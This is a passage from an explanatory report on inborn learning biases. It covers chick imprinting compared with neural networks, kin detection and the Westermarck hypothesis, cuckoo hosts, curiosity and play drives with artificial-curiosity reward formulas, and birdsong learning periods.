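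*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this "one-shot" learning and contrasts it with machine learning systems that typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. The comparison understates how much the chick sees, because a bird that takes in one view a second for 12 hours a day sees about 300,000 images in a week, even if they all show the same thing.

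A fairer comparison gives the network the same images as the chick. Wood's group built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks on the recordings. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), convolutional networks trained this way solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. Convolutional networks have some visual structure built in, because they apply the same local feature detectors across the whole image. Vision transformers have much less of this structure, but they also succeeded in the 2023 study.

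Images that follow each other closely usually show the same object, so the transformers learned to represent them in similar ways. Chicks do something comparable. When researchers alternated two objects every few seconds, the chicks later found it hard to learn to tell them apart. They had no such difficulty when the interval was half an hour. In nature, linking views seen close together would help a chick learn that the front and side of a hen belong to the same mother. Chicks also seek out variety at first. After 15 minutes with a coloured light, they pressed a pedal to see a different colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one.

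These results weaken the case for detailed inborn knowledge of objects, since a general learner given the right stream of images can acquire what the chick acquires. They do not show that the chick's brain works like a transformer. The researchers chose the network's objective and measured its success by training a small classifier on labelled examples, whereas a chick receives no labels and shows what it recognises by walking towards it.

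*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) removed that advantage by putting artificial agents in the virtual chamber and letting them move for themselves. The agents learned by reinforcement, with a reward for curiosity but none for staying near the object. They developed a preference for the object they had been raised with, rather like imprinting. But most of them recognised it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did.

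## How animals and people identify kin

An animal can spread copies of its genes by having offspring, and also by helping relatives, who probably carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. A gene that leads its bearers to help others will spread if

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises because of the help. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that a given gene in the helper is also present in the recipient because both inherited it from the same recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that if a woman helps her sister, she has one fewer child and her sister raises three more. If they are full sisters, rB is 1.5, which is greater than C (1), so selection favours helping. For half-sisters rB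 is only 0.75, so selection favours not helping.

Relatedness also matters for sex, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Identifying kin would therefore be useful both for deciding whom to help and for choosing a mate.

Animals and people can't sense r directly, but they can rely on a simple cue instead. Whether a gene for helping spreads depends on the average r of everyone who triggers the cue. Suppose a gene makes a child help any baby its mother nurses, and that 80% of those babies are full siblings, 15% are half-siblings and 5% are unrelated (invented figures). The average r is then about 0.44. If B is 3 and C is 1, rB is about 1.3, which is greater than C, so the gene spreads even though the child sometimes helps an unrelated baby.

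### Which cues animals and people use

Researchers have found evidence for several cues, and many species probably combine them:

- **Shared rearing.** Unrelated ground squirrels that grow up in the same nest later treat each other much as siblings do.
- **Smell.** Golden hamsters that have lived only with unrelated animals since birth can still distinguish the scent of unfamiliar relatives from that of strangers, probably by comparing it with their own.
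- **Resemblance to self.** Lisa DeBruine, a psychologist, digitally blended people's faces with those of strangers. People found the opposite-sex faces that resembled their own more trustworthy but less appealing for a brief affair, which is the combination a kin detector should produce.
- **A mother's care for a newborn.** A child who sees its mother nursing a baby is almost certainly looking at a brother or sister. Younger siblings can't use this cue, since they were not alive when their older siblings were born.

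Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue in *The architecture of human kin detection* that an animal could not discover these cues by trial and error, because it would already have to know who its relatives were to learn which features predict relatedness. They conclude that the genome must specify the main cues. Human parents can tell a child who its brothers are, so in people the argument needs a further test of whether the cues have an effect beyond that of beliefs about who is related.

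### The survey of siblings

Lieberman and her colleagues proposed that the brain keeps a "kinship index", a running estimate of its owner's relatedness to each familiar person, and that this index influences both altruism and sexual aversion. They gave questionnaires to more than 600 people, most of them around 20 years old. One asked how many favours the respondent had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others asked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or how wrong they considered incest between a brother and sister they did not know.

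The researchers counted the cue of a mother's care as present if the respondent had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. They then measured how strongly each answer correlated with the number of years the two had lived together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Correlation with years together, mother's care cue absent | Correlation with years together, mother's care cue present |
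|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Among people without the cue, who were mostly younger siblings, help and aversion rose with the number of years they had lived with the sibling. When the cue was present, both were high however long the two had lived together. The researchers estimate that a person without the cue needs to live with a sibling for 14 to 18 years to reach the same level.

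A stable or religious family might keep its children together longer and also teach them to condemn incest. But moral opposition rose only with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, not with a sibling of the same sex, which a general effect of family life would not explain. (The same-sex comparison included just 30 people.)

The evidence for the mother's care cue is weaker than the table suggests. In the study of help, only 26 of the 128 younger siblings lacked the cue, and siblings without it were almost always step-siblings or half-siblings through the father, so the study largely compared full siblings with less closely related children. The cue's definition also includes the respondent's certainty about the mother. Lieberman and colleagues found that the cue predicted help better than either of its components alone or what respondents reported about kinship, but a questionnaire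 cannot fully separate these factors.

Lieberman and colleagues also claim that time together predicts behaviour better than conscious belief. Their data support this for sexual aversion but not for help. Among younger siblings, years together still predicted all three measures of aversion after the researchers controlled for beliefs, while beliefs predicted none of them after they controlled for years together. For help, beliefs about kinship retained a correlation of 0.29, and years together only 0.12. So people seem to take account of what they know when deciding whom to help, while their disgust depends more on whom they grew up with. Later research in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina again linked help for siblings to both cues, but found no effect of seeing one's father care for the baby.

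### Couples who grew up together

The idea behind the aversion measures dates to 1891, when Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an inborn aversion to sex with each other. He also made the separate claim that this aversion gave rise to the incest taboo. Sigmund Freud argued instead that people want incest and the taboo restrains them, and his view helped push Westermarck's aside until the 1960s.

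The anthropologist Arthur Wolf revived Westermarck's hypothesis that people raised together feel little sexual attraction to each other. He used records from northern Taiwan, where some families adopted a small girl, raised her with their son and later married the two. In the usual kind of arranged marriage, bride and groom first met on their wedding day. *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction* (Wolf, 1970) reported that women who married a childhood companion had fewer children and were more likely to divorce or take lovers. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) summarises his later figures from more than 14,000 marriages. Couples who met as strangers had 25% more children than couples who grew up together, who divorced 2.5 times as often. Both differences were larger when the girl had arrived before the age of three. The anthropologist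 Shapiro (2013) reports that men in these marriages also visited prostitutes more than better-off men did, which suggests that they lacked interest in their wives rather than in sex.

Critics have other explanations. The adopted girls often suffered harsh treatment, and these marriages had low status. Families also raised the couple as brother and sister and told them otherwise only around the time of the marriage, so the couple may have felt that they were breaking the incest taboo. Low status can't easily explain why the age at adoption mattered, because all these marriages had low status. Mistreatment could, because a girl adopted younger would have endured it for longer. In Lebanon, some cousins grow up almost as siblings and then marry. In one village there, the anthropologist Justine McCabe found that these couples had 23% fewer children than other couples and four times the divorce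 rate. Couples in both places still had more than four children on average, so growing up together did not eliminate sexual desire, even if it weakened it.

### The dispute over the kibbutz

Joseph Shepher looked for the same effect in Israeli kibbutzim, collective farms where children lived from birth in a children's house with about 15 others their age and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. He expected about 4% of marriages to be between members of the same group, or around 110 of the 2,769 he studied. Shor and Simchai report that he found only 14, and that none of these couples had been together for all of their first six years. (The abstract of his 1971 paper, on PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* page, gives the number as zero, presumably because it leaves out those 14.) Shepher concluded that early contact produces a lasting aversion. John Hartung later reanalysed the data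 and found that the marriage rate was close to what chance would predict, given how many other partners were available.

Marriage is also a poor measure of desire, since most kibbutz children met many other people in the army before they married. Shor and Simchai therefore asked about desire directly, in interviews with 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had each shared a group with peers from birth to at least the age of six.

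| Strongest feeling towards members of the group | Share of the 60 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Strong attraction to at least one | 33.3% |
| Moderate attraction to at least one | 20% |
| Indifference | 43.3% |
| Aversion | 3.3% (two women) |

Only three people had had full consensual intercourse with someone in their group. Half of the interviewees said they had felt no attraction, or had not acted on it, because they did not want to damage the group. Others mentioned adults' disapproval. One woman who dated a groupmate in her twenties recalled people asking whether it was incest. Several earlier studies had also reported strong pressure against such matches. Shepher had claimed that parents welcomed them, but his evidence was one parent's joke. Shor and Simchai conclude that a close-knit group discourages romance because a failed affair would hurt everyone in it.

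Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell (2012) replied in *The Israeli Kibbutzim and the Westermarck Hypothesis* that the younger interviewees had not had a true kibbutz childhood, since many children were sleeping at their parents' homes by the 1970s. If so, the greater attraction among younger people would support Westermarck. Shor and Simchai (2012) answered in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before the age of six. They also thought that younger people spoke more freely because attitudes to sex had relaxed. Their answer addresses the sleeping arrangements but not another critic's worry that interviewees may have exaggerated their feelings to please the interviewer.

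A survey by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel seemed to contradict the interviews. Among 49 people who grew up in kibbutzim, men who had lived longer with a female groupmate found the idea of sex with her less appealing. Women showed the reverse pattern, which Westermarck's theory does not predict. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) points out that the survey averaged each person's feelings about all their groupmates, while the interviews counted attraction to any one of them. A man who desired one girl in his group but disliked the thought of sex with the other five would count as attracted in the interviews and averse in the survey. The survey also asked about current feelings, often decades after the group had split up.

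Shor concedes a more serious gap, that the interviews did not measure how attracted people were to anyone outside the group. One man said he fantasized about the girls in his group, but more about other girls. If that was typical, growing up together weakened attraction without removing it, and the interviews would support a modest version of Westermarck's claim.

Both studies also found that people judged sex between siblings far more harshly than sex between groupmates, although kibbutz children spent more time with their groupmates. Shor takes this as evidence that the incest taboo is powerful. Defenders of an inborn kin detector can reply that seeing one's mother care for a baby is a cue to kinship, and that this cue was missing for groupmates. Shor thinks kibbutz children rarely saw their mothers tending a new baby, but the afternoon visits gave them some opportunity.

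Evidence from Taiwan, Lebanon and the answers of American siblings fairly consistently suggests that growing up together reduces sexual interest. It does not show that a shared childhood reliably produces disgust by itself, as Westermarck thought, and the kibbutz interviews count against that claim. His explanation of the incest taboo remains unproven, since people may condemn incest for reasons unrelated to their own feelings. Specialists still disagree about the theory. Shapiro thinks Westermarck was mainly right, while *Interrogating the Westermarck Hypothesis* (2007) objects that it cannot explain why some forms of incest are more common than others.

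### Cues without kinship, and kinship without cues

Step-siblings and adopted siblings provide a direct test because they know they are not related. Among people with older step- or adoptive siblings, Lieberman and colleagues found that more years together still went with more help (a correlation of 0.38 in 22 pairs) and, in men, with more disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling (0.47 in 16 pairs). The samples are very small, but the result fits their earlier survey, *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003), which linked growing up together to opposition to incest, even when the children were unrelated.

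Siblings who grow up apart share half their genes but lack the childhood cues to kinship, so the theory predicts neither special generosity nor sexual aversion when they meet as adults. Stories of strong attraction between reunited siblings fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence, since siblings who feel nothing unusual have little reason to report it. The psychologists Irene Bevc and Irwin Silverman, who studied siblings separated in early childhood, concluded that growing up together acts as a barrier to intercourse in particular, not to sexual interest in general.

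Parents who adopt a baby receive nearly all the cues that birth parents do, apart from pregnancy and birth. The baby is helpless, lives with them and becomes familiar through thousands of hours of care. By the standard of Hamilton's rule, their devotion to an unrelated child is an error. But they know the child is not genetically theirs and would not call their love an error, because they want the child to do well, not to spread their genes.

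The mismatch is greater with pets, which belong to another species. Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks trigger care in adults, and puppies and kittens share these features with babies. The psychologist John Archer has compared pets to parasites such as cuckoos, which get other species to raise their young, because pets receive food and affection through responses that evolved for children. The comparison is only partly fair, because dogs have guarded homes and helped hunters for thousands of years. Pets also do far less harm than cuckoos, since few owners have fewer children because of a pet.

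### Why cuckoo hosts feed the wrong chick

The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes out the other eggs and chicks, and the foster parents go on feeding it even when it is several times their size. Many of these hosts can recognise and throw out a cuckoo egg, yet they accept the chick. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993 in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo hosts*.

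A bird could learn what its own chicks look like from its first brood, then reject any chick that looks different. This fails if the first nest contains a cuckoo, because the cuckoo is the only chick there. The bird learns that its young look like cuckoos and rejects its own chicks for the rest of its life.

A simplified version of the argument shows how the costs compare. Let p be the chance that a cuckoo takes over a nest, and let the value of raising one's own brood be 1. By the time a host can reject a cuckoo chick, its own eggs have gone, so it saves only some effort and perhaps the chance to nest again. Call that saving s. In each later season, a bird that learns from its first brood gains or loses, compared with one that accepts every chick, as follows:

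- It gains s if its first brood was its own and this year's nest has a cuckoo, which has a probability of (1 − p) × p.
- It loses 1 if its first brood was a cuckoo and this year's chicks are its own, which has a probability of p × (1 − p).

net effect per later season = p(1 − p)(s − 1)

A bird that learns what its chicks look like from its first brood can learn the wrong thing. If a cuckoo hatched in that first nest, the bird will later reject its own chicks and lose a whole brood. If the first chicks were its own, it can later reject a cuckoo chick and save a fraction of a brood, s. A cuckoo in the first nest and not in a later one is as likely as the reverse, so learning is harmful whenever s is less than 1, however common cuckoos are. If cuckoos parasitize a fifth of nests and s is 0.3, a bird that learns loses an average of about 0.11 of a brood in each later season.

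Eggs are different because the cuckoo's egg lies beside the host's own. Even a bird whose first nest contains a cuckoo egg sees its own eggs too, so it will not learn to reject them. At worst, it will learn to accept that type of cuckoo egg as well.

### How coots solve the problem

American coots often lay eggs in each other's nests, so a coot has to distinguish its own chicks from those of another coot, which is much harder than spotting a young cuckoo. Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon showed in 2010 that coots use the first chicks to hatch as a template and discriminate against later chicks that do not match it. They moved chicks between nests to control which ones the parents met first. When those first chicks were another pair's, the parents discriminated against their own offspring, the kind of mistake Lotem described.

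In natural nests, coots rarely make this mistake, because their own eggs reliably hatch first. A warbler alone with a cuckoo chick has no such cue. Coots also learn their template from the current brood, so a mistake with one brood need not affect every later one.

### When selection can repair an exploited cue

Lorenz's goslings followed his boots by accident, and their mistake did not lead to boots that were better at attracting goslings. Cuckoos, however, benefit from fooling their hosts. Those that best match the host's cues leave the most young, so the cues become less reliable as these cuckoos spread. Many cuckoos now lay eggs that closely resemble their hosts' eggs. But this exploitation also creates steady selection on the hosts to resist it, which a rare accident does not.

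Selection can repair the weakness only if the host has better information and can use it without too many serious mistakes. Coots can use hatching order, and many cuckoo hosts can recognize their own eggs by sight. Naomi Langmore and her colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo has hatched. One trigger is a single chick in the nest, since a young cuckoo is always alone by the time the fairy-wrens leave. This rule doesn't depend on learning from the first brood, so it avoids Lotem's trap, but a fairy-wren with only one surviving chick of its own may abandon that too.

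The repair also takes generations, and the exploiter can change during that time. This cuckoo's chicks already beg with calls much like those of fairy-wren chicks. Dog breeders can give a breed a flatter, more babyish face within decades. That is only one or two human generations, far too short a time for selection to change how people respond to such faces.

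## Curiosity and play as inborn drives

A chick looks for its mother and a hungry mouse looks for food, but young animals also spend a lot of time on activities that lead to neither. Even a hungry rat will often inspect a rearranged nest box before it eats. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that theorists had mostly ignored such behaviour until about fifteen years earlier. Clark Hull's influential theory held that everything an animal does either serves a bodily need, such as hunger, thirst, sex or avoiding pain, or became attractive because it helped satisfy one. On this theory, a monkey that enjoys puzzles must have learned to enjoy them because they once led to something like food.

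### Working and suffering to explore

The monkeys that Harry Harlow and his colleagues studied in 1950 did not fit this theory. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes them handling a complicated mechanical puzzle for many hours and learning to unlatch it without mistakes, although opening it brought no food or water. Other monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a "manipulation drive".

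An earlier set of experiments measured how much discomfort rats would accept in order to explore. *Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) collected studies in which a rat had to cross an electrified grid to reach something it might want. The experimenters counted its crossings in 20 minutes, returning it to the start after each one. To study exploration, H. W. Nissen put a small maze beyond the grid and furnished it with wood shavings, blocks, corks and a rubber mat. His 20 male rats came straight from cages with plenty of food and water, and they had about ten seconds in the maze after each crossing.

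| What lay beyond the grid | Condition of the rats | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's own young | About 15 hours after birth | 22.4 |
| Water | One day without water | 20.4 |
| Food | Three days without food | 18.2 |
| Maze with objects | Fed and watered | 6.0 |
| Water | Not deprived, males | 3.7 |
| Nothing | Males, one day after mating | 2.95 |
| Food | Not deprived, males | 2.7 |

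Rats crossed the grid to reach the maze about twice as often as to reach an empty box or food they did not need. By this measure, curiosity was far weaker than severe hunger or thirst. The comparison somewhat understates curiosity, because a rat kept from food stays hungry throughout the test while a maze becomes more familiar with each visit. Crossings to the maze fell from 48 in the first five minutes to 20 in the last five. Nissen also warned that his rats varied greatly and that his results were not fully reliable statistically. By his method, the difference from the rats offered water had about a 92% chance of being real.

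The rats' behaviour does not by itself show that exploration is a primary reward. Nissen suggested that hunger pangs might make a young animal move about at random, and that because it sometimes finds food this way, it might come to like new places by associating them with food.

Berlyne and the psychologist Robert White made two arguments against this explanation. First, babies begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Second, a learned reward normally loses its power if it stops leading to a primary reward, but the chance to explore stays attractive even when no primary reward follows.

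Whether curiosity appears too early to have been learned depends on what counts as exploring. Mothers' reports published in 1903 described babies staring passively in their second week but showing "curiosity proper" only at around the fifth month, after hundreds of feeds. The persistence of curiosity is better evidence that it is inborn, because an association learned from feeding would not explain why exploring stays attractive when it brings no food. The chicks in the imprinting studies are further evidence, since they pressed a pedal just to see a light of a different colour.

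Exploration helps animals survive, because an animal that knows its surroundings finds food and escape routes more easily. Both arguments are compatible with this. The dispute was over whether each animal has to discover the benefit for itself or is rewarded for exploring from the start of its life, as the best-performing learners in the Boxes experiment were.

White accepted that curiosity was inborn but disliked the growing list of drives. Hunger comes from a shortage in the body and ends with a meal. Curiosity doesn't come from any such shortage, and it fades gradually. An animal may even seek out things that increase its curiosity, which makes no sense if the reward comes from reducing a drive. White proposed that exploring, handling objects and being active all serve a general urge to deal effectively with the environment.

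### Dopamine and advance information

If satisfying curiosity is rewarding, the neurons that respond to food and water might respond to information as well. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested this with two macaque monkeys. On each trial a monkey moved its eyes to one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later received a large or a small drink of water. Its choice had no effect on the size of the drink. After one colour, a shape appeared that indicated which size was coming, and after the other, the shape was random.

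Within days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. Because the information might have helped them get ready to drink, the researchers added a second shape that was always informative, so that the monkeys could learn the size of the drink in time to prepare whichever colour they chose. Both still preferred to find out early, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

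The researchers then recorded 47 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons by their electrical behaviour. Many fired more when the informative target appeared and less when the random one did. The same neurons also signalled the expected amount of water. The difference in firing between the two targets was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when the preference was stronger.

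The simple learning rule from the start of this report does not predict this result if water is the only reward. If a large drink is worth 10 and a small one 2, and there is no discounting, both colours should have a value of 6, the average, and the monkey should be indifferent. Information may be a small reward in itself, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out other possibilities. Good news raises the monkey's expectation by 4 and bad news lowers it by 4, so if good news counts for more than bad, the informative colour has a higher value. A monkey might also enjoy looking forward to a large drink.

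People may instead want early news because, if it is good, they can enjoy looking forward to the outcome for longer. *The value of what's to come* supports this idea with brain scans of people. It found a signal for the pleasure of anticipation in a region at the front of the brain, separate from the signal for the expected reward itself. Activity in the midbrain areas that contain dopamine neurons followed changes in the combined value of the reward and the wait for it.

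*To know or not to know*, a review of research on animals, presents the opposing interpretation that resolving uncertainty can itself be a primary reward. Monkeys and people want information more when they are more uncertain, and some neurons in the cortex represent the value of that information. These findings are consistent with an appetite for information, but the information in the monkey experiment was always about water. Wanting to know how much water is coming is quite different from the interest Harlow's monkeys took in a latch.

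*Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements* (Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre, 2013) cites many recordings in which dopamine neurons also responded to an unexpected light or sound that had never accompanied a reward such as food or drink. Animals will even learn an action just because it causes such an event. Some researchers concluded that these bursts of dopamine help an animal discover which of its movements caused a change, and are not for maximising reward.

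Mirolli and colleagues combine this view with the standard one by proposing that surprising events are temporary rewards, while food remains rewarding for life. When a young animal happens to press something and a light comes on, dopamine strengthens whatever movement the animal has just made. After enough repetitions, the animal can turn on the light at will, so the light no longer surprises or rewards it. By then it has learned an action it can use later if the light turns out to lead to food. The researchers simulated a robot that had to learn several skills before it could reach its reward. When the task was complex enough, only the version with both kinds of reward performed well.

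### How to program curiosity

Researchers in artificial intelligence have written several rules of this kind. Barto dates Jürgen Schmidhuber's first methods for artificial curiosity and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus" to 1991. The learner's machinery stays the same in all of them, because curiosity only adds something to the reward r. These are the most common forms:

- **Prediction error:** r = (what happened − what the learner predicted)²
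- **Learning progress:** r = average error a while ago − average error now
- **Count-based bonus:** r = β / √N, where N is the number of times the learner has been in this state and β sets the size of the bonus

A learner rewarded for prediction error seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. This works well when everything becomes predictable with practice. But if the learner comes across a television showing random static, it can never predict the next pattern of dots. Its error stays high and so does its reward, so it may never stop watching. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

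The table compares the television with a machine whose hidden pattern the learner can work out in five visits. The errors are invented averages, and β is 10.

| Visit | Machine: error | Machine: progress | Television: error | Television: progress | Count-based bonus for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
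| 5 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.1 |

Suppose a learner can watch a television showing random static or explore a machine it can learn to understand. If it is rewarded for prediction error, the reward misfires and it always prefers the television, because the static keeps surprising it but teaches it nothing. If it is rewarded for learning progress, it explores the machine until it understands it, then looks elsewhere because neither object offers any more reward.

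The count-based bonus depends on how the learner tells states apart. If it treats the television as one state, the bonus shrinks as the table shows. If it treats every new pattern of dots as a separate state, N is always 1 and the bonus stays at 10.

Learning progress has its own weaknesses. The error on static varies by chance from moment to moment, so a learner that compares only two moments will often see progress where there is none. It has to average over many. A learner may also make no progress on a difficult subject in the first hours, and could give it up just before it began to make sense. Finally, someone has to decide which experiences belong together, because a learner that cannot tell the machine from the television cannot measure its progress on the machine.

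The monkeys that chose advance information did not behave as if they were rewarded for visual surprise. The random shapes were as hard to predict as the informative ones, so such a reward would have made the two colours equally attractive.

Animals seem to change what they find interesting as they learn. In 1957 William Dember and his colleagues put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with horizontal stripes along one loop and vertical stripes along the other. To a running rat, horizontal stripes look nearly constant while vertical ones keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. A second experiment paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, which made the stripes the more complex option, and the rats shifted towards the stripes. Dember concluded that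 animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that the complexity they prefer rises with experience. Berlyne similarly thought that moderate novelty is the most attractive and that extreme novelty repels.

A reward for learning progress would produce much the same pattern, since a learner makes no progress on things that are already familiar or still far too complex. It would not explain why novelty can frighten animals, which presumably have a separate inborn alarm response that competes with their curiosity. According to *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, many animals show both a preference for novelty and a fear of it, and experiments with robots have shown that curiosity can organise learning into developmental stages without anyone scheduling them.

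### Is there one drive for control?

White's general urge to deal effectively with the world has a modern mathematical relative called empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence what happens to it:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here s is the agent's present situation, a is a fixed-length sequence of actions, and s′ is the situation afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all the probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. When the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach. An animal that can get to eight places then has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one pinned in place has 0. Random static also contributes nothing, because the viewer's actions do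 not affect it.

Jacob Cannell, the critic of Soares from the first section, thinks evolution relied mainly on a general drive of this kind, together with curiosity. A baby has to learn to control its limbs, and a reward for control would teach it to do so without an inborn plan for each movement. The same reward would make the child want to influence its parents, whose beliefs and moods largely determine what it can do. Cannell believes the wish for status grows out of this.

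Cannell supports his view with a young dog and cat that he watched inventing games together. In their main game, the dog chases the cat and tries to hold it down. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog did, but it learned that it nearly always lost at wrestling. It then began running for safety or ambushing the dog from places with an escape route. Cannell argues that avoiding loss of control explains this more simply than a separate inborn dislike of every way of being trapped.

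Steven Byrnes replies that nobody can work out what will be empowering without knowing what lies ahead. Lock picks are useful in a city, useless weight on a mountain and a liability if the police search you. A newborn knows even less about its future than an adult does. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans do not, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes takes this as a sign that babies have inborn urges towards particular movements, such as grasping, standing and walking.

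Play-fighting presumably makes a kitten better at real fights, but perhaps not until years later, so the kitten can't discover this benefit by trial and error. Byrnes sees no way for the kitten to calculate that wrestling is better than lying on a comfortable sofa, and concludes that evolution made wrestling itself rewarding. As evidence, he notes that each species has its own play signals, such as a dog lowering its front legs or a human laughing, and that rats still play together after researchers remove their cortex. The wish to play therefore doesn't depend on concepts or plans in the cortex, though these rats still have other brain regions that can learn, including the striatum.

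Cannell disagrees. He says bats flap because their arms are built for it, and babies are experimenting in the same way when they flail their short arms. An empowerment drive needs no knowledge of the distant future, since the animal can estimate its options from what it currently knows and revise the estimate as it learns. He also thinks we can learn little about people from rats without a cortex, because people depend on the cortex far more than rats do. But he grants that animals may start with some knowledge of how to fight, and that empowerment doesn't explain why they hold back their claws and bite softly.

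Byrnes's account of play seems stronger. An animal that cared only about keeping its options open would have no obvious reason to start a game that usually ends with it on its back. Cannell's account is attractive as an explanation of the cat's tactics during the game. Their positions on how babies acquire motor control are closer than they sound, because an inborn urge to stand could start a baby off and a more general reward for control could refine its movements. Neither has a test that would show how much the urge and the general reward each contribute.

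### Abilities that foraging did not require

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised a related puzzle around 1870. He had lived among foraging and small-scale farming peoples and judged them nearly as intelligent as educated Europeans. Yet he thought their way of life demanded hardly more intelligence than an ape has. Since selection cannot prepare a species for mathematics it will do thousands of years later, Wallace concluded that some higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

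The psychologist Steven Pinker has answered that Wallace greatly underestimated foraging. Foragers track animals from faint signs, set traps, make poisons and detoxify plants. They also negotiate and use language to pass on what they know. On this view, natural selection would have favoured minds that reason about causes and share their conclusions, and later generations applied the same abilities to physics and law, by analogy and in new combinations.

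Pinker's answer explains the capacity better than it explains the desire to use it on questions with no practical use. Curiosity and play may help explain that desire. Three claims about them are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

The drive to explore and play may have been adaptive. The simulations described earlier show how a reward for novelty can raise fitness. Barto argues more generally that an animal that has already learned what it can do to its surroundings can solve a new problem by combining skills it has, instead of starting from single movements. Exploration also takes time and exposes animals to danger, so selection probably would not have kept it without some benefit. Renner (1988), in *Learning During Exploration*, proposed that one of its functions is to put an animal where useful information is available. He worked with rats from enriched and impoverished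 cages, which were already known to explore differently, so experience evidently affects how the drive operates.

It is harder to show whether play-fighting in particular makes animals better fighters. Young animals that play more may simply be healthier and better fed, and so would do well as adults anyway. A convincing test would have to change how much an animal plays without changing its food, health or other social contact.

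Another claim is that much of what curiosity now produces is a by-product. Proving theorems about prime numbers didn't help our ancestors leave more children, so selection can't have favoured an interest in primes as such. The mathematician who refuses the drug in the first section is pursuing an interest that grew out of inborn rewards, though those rewards didn't evolve to produce it. Many other products of curiosity, such as better traps and medicines, help people survive, so "by-product" describes chess and number theory much better than it describes invention in general.

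The remaining claim is that the drive put no upper limit on what people learn. A meal ends hunger, but solving a puzzle ends only the interest in that puzzle. If Dember was right that experience keeps raising the preferred level of complexity, a curious learner will always want something a little harder than what it has mastered, and a forager will never reach a point where it knows enough. However, unlimited curiosity doesn't give an animal unlimited ability. Harlow's monkeys worked at latches for hours, but monkeys have not learned to design locks.

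## Timing: sensitive periods, birdsong and puberty

Some things are useful to an animal only if it learns them by a certain time, so a genome can also steer learning through timing. It can make a circuit easy to change for a few weeks and stable afterwards, or keep a reward weak in childhood and strengthen it in adulthood, without having to specify what the animal will learn. Asterisk describes Byrnes's steering subsystem as controlling when the rest of the brain learns as well as what it learns from. A chick, for example, can imprint only during a window of a few days. AI developers make a comparable choice when they order the stages of training.

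### How a young finch memorises a song

Male zebra finches court females with a song of three to seven syllables, sung in a nearly fixed order. Each syllable lasts 50 to 150 milliseconds. A young male has to learn his song, usually from his father. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Duke University, reports that a young male memorises what he hears between about day 25 and day 60 after hatching, and that forty hearings a day can be enough. A bird that first hears song after this period never learns to sing normally.

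He begins to practise at around day 40, before the memorising period has ended. At first he produces a noisy babble, which turns into recognisable but variable syllables. Over the following weeks he sings tens or hundreds of thousands of renditions. By about day 90 the song has "crystallised", meaning it hardly varies between renditions.

In white-crowned sparrows, memorising a song and practising it can be eight to ten months apart. Sparrows deafened during this gap developed badly abnormal songs, although they had already memorised a tutor's song. A bird therefore needs to hear its own voice to use the memory, but it does not need to hear the tutor again. A zebra finch can practise successfully with no other bird present.

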